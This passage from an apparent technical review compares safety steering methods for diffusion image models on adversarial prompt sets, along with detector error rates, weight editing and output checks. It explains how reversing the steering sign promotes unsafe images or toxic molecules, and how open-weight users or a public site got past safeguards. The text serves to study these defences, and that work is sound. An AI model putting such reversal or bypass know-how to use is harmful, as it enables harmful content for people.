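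Step 3 recomputes the estimate and gets the same value, but the new estimate depends on xₜ₋ₕ only through simple arithmetic. As the algorithm is written, the gradient therefore runs back through the decoder and the vision-language model but skips the diffusion network. Like the flat bottom of a chemical penalty, the threshold in step 5 applies no steering while the model rates the image acceptable.

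Tan and colleagues tried two sources for ℓ. For the first, they used CLIP to compare the image with 17 words related to nudity and with the names of 100 everyday objects and creatures. For the second, they asked InternVL2-8B, a model that answers questions about images, whether the image contained nudity or sexual content, and used the odds of "Yes" against "No".

The table gives the share of images that NudeNet flagged as unsafe on four sets of adversarial prompts, all with Stable Diffusion v1.4. SAFREE steers by removing unwanted components from the prompt's encoding. CURE changes the model's weights, and its figures come from its own paper. The FID column covers 30,000 harmless captions.

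| Method | P4D | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | UnlearnDiffAtk | FID | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 93.4% | 74.7% | 95.2% | 67.6% | 20.5 | 4.0 |
| SAFREE | 40.4% | 8.8% | 59.0% | 25.4% | 23.5 | 5.3 |
| CURE | 10.7% | 1.3% | 16.9% | 28.1% | – | – |
| Steering with CLIP | 10.5% | 10.1% | 15.5% | 21.8% | 20.7 | 6.7 |
| Steering with InternVL2 | 11.2% | 1.3% | 11.5% | 7.8% | 21.1 | 10.3 |

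Steering with InternVL2 gave the lowest or joint-lowest rate on three of the four sets and hardly affected harmless images, but each image took about two and a half times as long to generate. The Ring-A-Bell set has only 79 prompts, so a rate of 1.3% is one image, and the true rate could be several percent.

Image quality suffered more on newer models. CLIP steering on Stable Diffusion 3 cut the unsafe rates from 57–70% to 14–22%, but it raised FID on harmless captions from 29.0 to 56.3. Tan and colleagues call this slightly degraded, although FID almost doubled. On version 3.5, FID rose from 25.6 to 35.3. A larger vision-language model did not reliably steer better. In a smaller test, the 4-billion-parameter version of InternVL2 left more unsafe images on all four sets than the 2-billion-parameter version.

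### Optimising the latent image

Ahn, Yoon and Baik (2026), in *EGLOCE*, designed a method to run on top of other safeguards. EGLOCE adjusts the latent, Stable Diffusion's compressed version of the image, several times within a step:

1. Compute the clean estimate and decode it into an image.
2. Use CLIP to measure the image's similarity to the unwanted concept (the repulsion energy) and to the user's prompt. The retention energy is minus the second similarity.
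3. Move the latent against the gradient of the total energy, with weight 10 on repulsion and 5 on retention.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 until there have been three updates, then denoise as usual.

The method does this only for 15 to 20 steps in the middle of the 50-step denoising process. Earlier changes can spoil the image, and later ones have little effect. The default settings require about 45 to 60 extra gradient computations per image, but Ahn and colleagues do not give a running time in seconds.

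They added EGLOCE to four safeguards, of which ESD and RECE change the model's weights. Each cell gives the result before and after adding EGLOCE. The percentages are again the share of images that NudeNet classified as unsafe, and FID is measured on harmless captions.

| Safeguard | P4D | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 58.3% → 58.9% | 29.1% → 22.8% | 40.6% → 41.7% | 13.8 → 13.7 |
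| SLD | 92.0% → 90.0% | 55.7% → 51.9% | 91.2% → 89.2% | 18.8 → 17.4 |
| RECE | 42.7% → 31.3% | 12.7% → 2.5% | 55.7% → 48.9% | 15.1 → 13.7 |
| SAFREE | 40.0% → 36.0% | 16.5% → 12.7% | 52.9% → 49.6% | 17.1 → 16.3 |

Most of the gains are modest, and two of the rates rose slightly with ESD. Using seven updates per step instead of three lowered the P4D rate with SAFREE from 36.0% to 26.7%, but sampling took longer and the images occasionally had visible artefacts. Removing the retention energy also lowered the rate, to 32.7%, but the images then matched harmless captions less well.

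Even the gain over SAFREE is uncertain. In the paper's supplement, the results for SAFREE with EGLOCE at its default settings are almost identical to the main table's results for SAFREE alone (39.7% on P4D, 16.5% on Ring-A-Bell and 52.9% on MMA-Diffusion). Either these rows are mislabelled or the improvement did not appear in that run.

Ahn and colleagues also acknowledge that their energy can fall without any visible change in the image, which is another case of misleading gradients. CLIP also measures artistic style poorly, because it captures a picture's subject better than its brushwork. When Ahn and colleagues tried to remove Van Gogh's style with SLD, a language model still recognised it in every test image, whether or not they added EGLOCE.

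### Misses and false alarms among a million requests

A method that steers only when a detector fires depends on the detector's accuracy. It doesn't correct unwanted content that the detector misses, and when the detector flags harmless content by mistake, it steers the output away from what the user asked for.

Suppose a service receives a million requests, and 2% of them would produce an unsafe image without steering. The detector misses 10% of unsafe images and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. When it flags an unsafe image, steering removes the unsafe content 90% of the time. These rates are invented, but the same calculation works with other rates.

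| | Number of images |
|---|---|
| Unsafe without steering | 20,000 |
| Missed by the detector, still unsafe | 2,000 |
| Detected, but steering fails | 1,800 |
| Unsafe images that remain | 3,800 |
| Harmless images steered by mistake | 49,000 |

Steering removes 81% of the unsafe images but leaves 3,800. Of the 67,000 images it alters, 73% were already harmless, because harmless requests are much more common. With a more sensitive detector that missed only 5% of unsafe images but raised false alarms on 10% of harmless ones, 2,900 unsafe images would remain and steering would alter 98,000 harmless ones.

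Tan and colleagues' sampler checks the image at every step. This makes misses less likely, because a harmful image goes uncorrected only if every check misses it. It also makes false alarms more likely, and a single one is enough to change a harmless image. Their tests on harmless captions measure only the average damage, and FID would barely change if steering ruined one image in a hundred and left the others alone.

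### When the judge resembles the detector

If the service in the example measured its success by running the same detector on the finished images, it would overlook the 2,000 images that the detector missed the first time. Among the 20,000 requests that lead to unsafe images, it would find at most 1,800 failures, or 9%, when the true figure is 19%. The measured rate would be lower still if steering had altered some images so that the detector no longer flagged them but a person would still judge them unsafe.

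Some published tests score images with a measure closely related to the one used for steering. Tan and colleagues also steered away from named celebrities, up to 18 at a time, and reported that the targeted people disappeared while others remained recognisable. They steered with one version of CLIP and scored the images with a smaller version from the same developer. In the tests of EGLOCE, the match between images and harmless captions improved with every safeguard, but that match was measured by CLIP similarity, which the retention energy directly increases. The nudity results are more independent because neither method steers with NudeNet.

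NudeNet also makes errors, however. *VisualErase* (2026) lists false alarms triggered by blurred patches, male torsos, clothed people and suits of armour. At a sensitive setting, NudeNet flagged 19.5% and 30.5% of the images in two test sets where a stricter check found no nudity.

It can also err in the other direction. *Decoupled Safety Control* (DSC, 2026) improves SLD and SAFREE by comparing two directions at each step, one that suppresses unwanted content and one that preserves the rest of the prompt. Where the two overlap, DSC can remove part of the overlap from the correction. The paper compares DSC with SGF, an earlier addition to the same two safeguards. Five doctoral students labelled 1,000 images per method without knowing which method had made each image, and several automatic detectors scored the same images. The table shows the share judged unsafe.

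| Method | NudeNet | ShieldGemma 2 | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLD with SGF | 29.7% | 43.1% | 44.1% |
| SLD with DSC | 16.9% | 12.8% | 15.3% |
| SAFREE with SGF | 42.3% | 51.4% | 47.9% |
| SAFREE with DSC | 16.7% | 7.2% | 13.1% |

DSC does better according to all three judges, but their estimates of how much unsafe content remains differ. NudeNet underestimated the amount by about a third for SLD with SGF and overestimated it for both versions with DSC. A flawed detector can therefore rank two methods correctly even when its absolute rates are wrong.

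A yes/no detector also counts a ruined image as safe. Kil and colleagues had a vision-language model sort images into four groups: safe, partly unsafe, fully unsafe and not relevant. The last group includes images that have collapsed into noise. On Ring-A-Bell, RECE produced no fully unsafe images, but 45.6% of its images were not relevant to the prompt, compared with 3.8% for the unsteered model. The sorting agreed with human labels on 83% of images overall, but only 70% for harassment.

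Their own steering method tries to avoid such collapse by moving the image towards a harmless counterpart of the unwanted concept, for example from "naked body" to "clothed person". It changes only the regions that match the unwanted concept. On Ring-A-Bell, 2.5% of the method's images were fully unsafe and 1.3% were irrelevant.

Absolute unsafe rates also vary between papers. Four papers tested SAFREE on Ring-A-Bell prompts with NudeNet as the detector and reported rates of 8.8%, 16.5%, 27.8% and 76.6%. The choice of prompts, the sampler and the detector's threshold can all change the rate, so rates from different papers are a weak basis for comparing methods.

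### Who runs the sampler

A steering term is part of the sampling program and doesn't change the model's weights. When a company runs the model on its own servers, it decides whether steering is on. When the weights are public, anyone who downloads them chooses the sampler and can leave steering out. In that case, steering helps those who want to avoid harmful images, such as a school or the operator of a children's app, but it doesn't stop someone who intends to produce them.

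Checks on finished images have the same weakness. Stable Diffusion came with a safety checker that withholds inappropriate images. Schramowski and colleagues went to lexica.art, a public site that ran the model, and tried prompts whose images they knew the checker would block. The site returned the images, apparently without restriction.

Another concern is that users may not know what the operator suppresses. Schramowski and colleagues recognise that similar techniques could be used for censorship, and they urge anyone who uses SLD to state openly which content it removes.

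### Reversing the sign

An energy function that can steer a diffusion model away from harmful samples can also steer it toward them. Steering away from a property uses the target p(x) exp(−λE(x)), where E(x) is higher for samples with that property. Changing the minus sign to a plus promotes the property, using the same energy and gradients.

Suppose E is 1 for unsafe samples and 0 for all others, and the model produces unsafe samples 2% of the time. At λ = 3, exact steering divides the odds of an unsafe sample by e³, or about 20, which lowers the share of unsafe samples to 0.1%. With the sign reversed, it multiplies the odds by 20 and raises the share to 29%. Schramowski and colleagues warn that reversing their guidance could yield a model that generates mainly inappropriate content. Reversed steering also has legitimate uses. For example, Singhal and colleagues steered towards toxic text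 to help testers.

Molecular design raises the same problem. A drug developer may use a network that predicts toxicity as an energy, so that the model proposes fewer toxic candidates. Reversing the sign of that energy would make the model favour toxic ones. Research and tools with a beneficial purpose that could also cause serious harm are called dual-use. A more accurate predictor would still be dual-use, because it would be better at steering the model towards toxic molecules as well as away from them.

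A harmful image can do damage as soon as someone shares it, whereas a molecular design is only a proposal. Someone still has to make the substance, and it may not behave as predicted. This leaves room for controls outside the model, such as restricting access to hazard predictors and having companies that synthesise DNA or chemicals screen their orders. Publishing a capable design model together with an accurate hazard predictor gives up the control over access.

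Reversed steering still cannot leave the model's support, which is one argument for safeguards that change the model itself.

### Filtered data, changed weights and output checks

Developers can remove harmful material before training. This filtering applies to everyone who uses the model, including people who run it themselves, but changing the filter means retraining the model. Filtering is also incomplete. Schramowski and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the names of 50 countries followed by the word "body". On average 35% of the images showed nudity, and for Japan more than 75% did, which reflects a bias in the training data. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) reduced these figures to about 9% and 12%. Version 2.0 still showed the bias, even though its developers had filtered sexual content from the diffusion model's training data. The bias was also stronger than in version 1.4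 with SLD. Filtering and SLD together worked better than either alone.

Filtering the training data can also weaken steering. SLD relies on what the diffusion model has learned about unwanted content, so Schramowski and colleagues advise against removing all of it from the data. A method that gets its energy from a separate vision-language model depends less on what the diffusion model has learned.

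Changing the weights of a trained model is much quicker than retraining it. *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) adjusts only the text encoder, which turns a prompt into numbers for the image network. The method trains on 250 pairs of prompts, each made up of an explicit prompt and a harmless counterpart. A second network learns to classify the encodings as explicit or harmless, while the encoder learns to make the two kinds indistinguishable. Another term in the training loss keeps the encodings of harmless prompts close to the originals.

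Farashah and colleagues prove that, with this approach, the rate of unwanted images for explicit prompts exceeds the rate for harmless prompts by at most the largest gap that any classifier from a suitable class can find between the two sets of encodings. If no such classifier can distinguish the two sets, the image network cannot either. The bound holds on average over a given distribution of prompts, so it does not cover every prompt someone might write.

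Training the new encoder took five seconds, and sampling takes no longer than before. Averaged over three sets of adversarial prompts, NudeNet flagged 92.6% of images from the original model, 82.3% with a strong setting of SLD, 55.6% with SAFREE and 1.1% with the new encoder. The new encoder degraded harmless images somewhat more than SAFREE did, with an FID of 14.0 against 11.0. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, the new encoder left 7.5% of images unsafe and SAFREE left 25.1%. In these tests, changing the weights was more robust than steering and took less computation to run.

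Removing a concept from a model's weights may not be permanent. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) found that later fine-tuning can weaken the removal, and Farashah and colleagues leave resistance to such relearning as an open problem.

Checking the finished image is easier than detecting unsafe content in blurred estimates of the clean image, and the check withholds flagged images rather than distorting them. In the example with a million requests, an output check with the same error rates would let through 2,000 unsafe images, compared with 3,800 under steering, because it withholds every unsafe image it detects. But 67,000 requests, including 49,000 harmless ones, would return nothing, whereas steering returns an image for every request.

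Combining steering with a check helps most when the two make different mistakes. A check that used the same detector as the steering could at best catch the 1,800 images on which steering had failed, and would again pass the 2,000 that the detector had missed. A check that also missed 10% of unsafe images, but independently of the first detector, would leave only about 380 of these 3,800. With a 5% false-alarm rate, it would also withhold about 50,000 harmless images.
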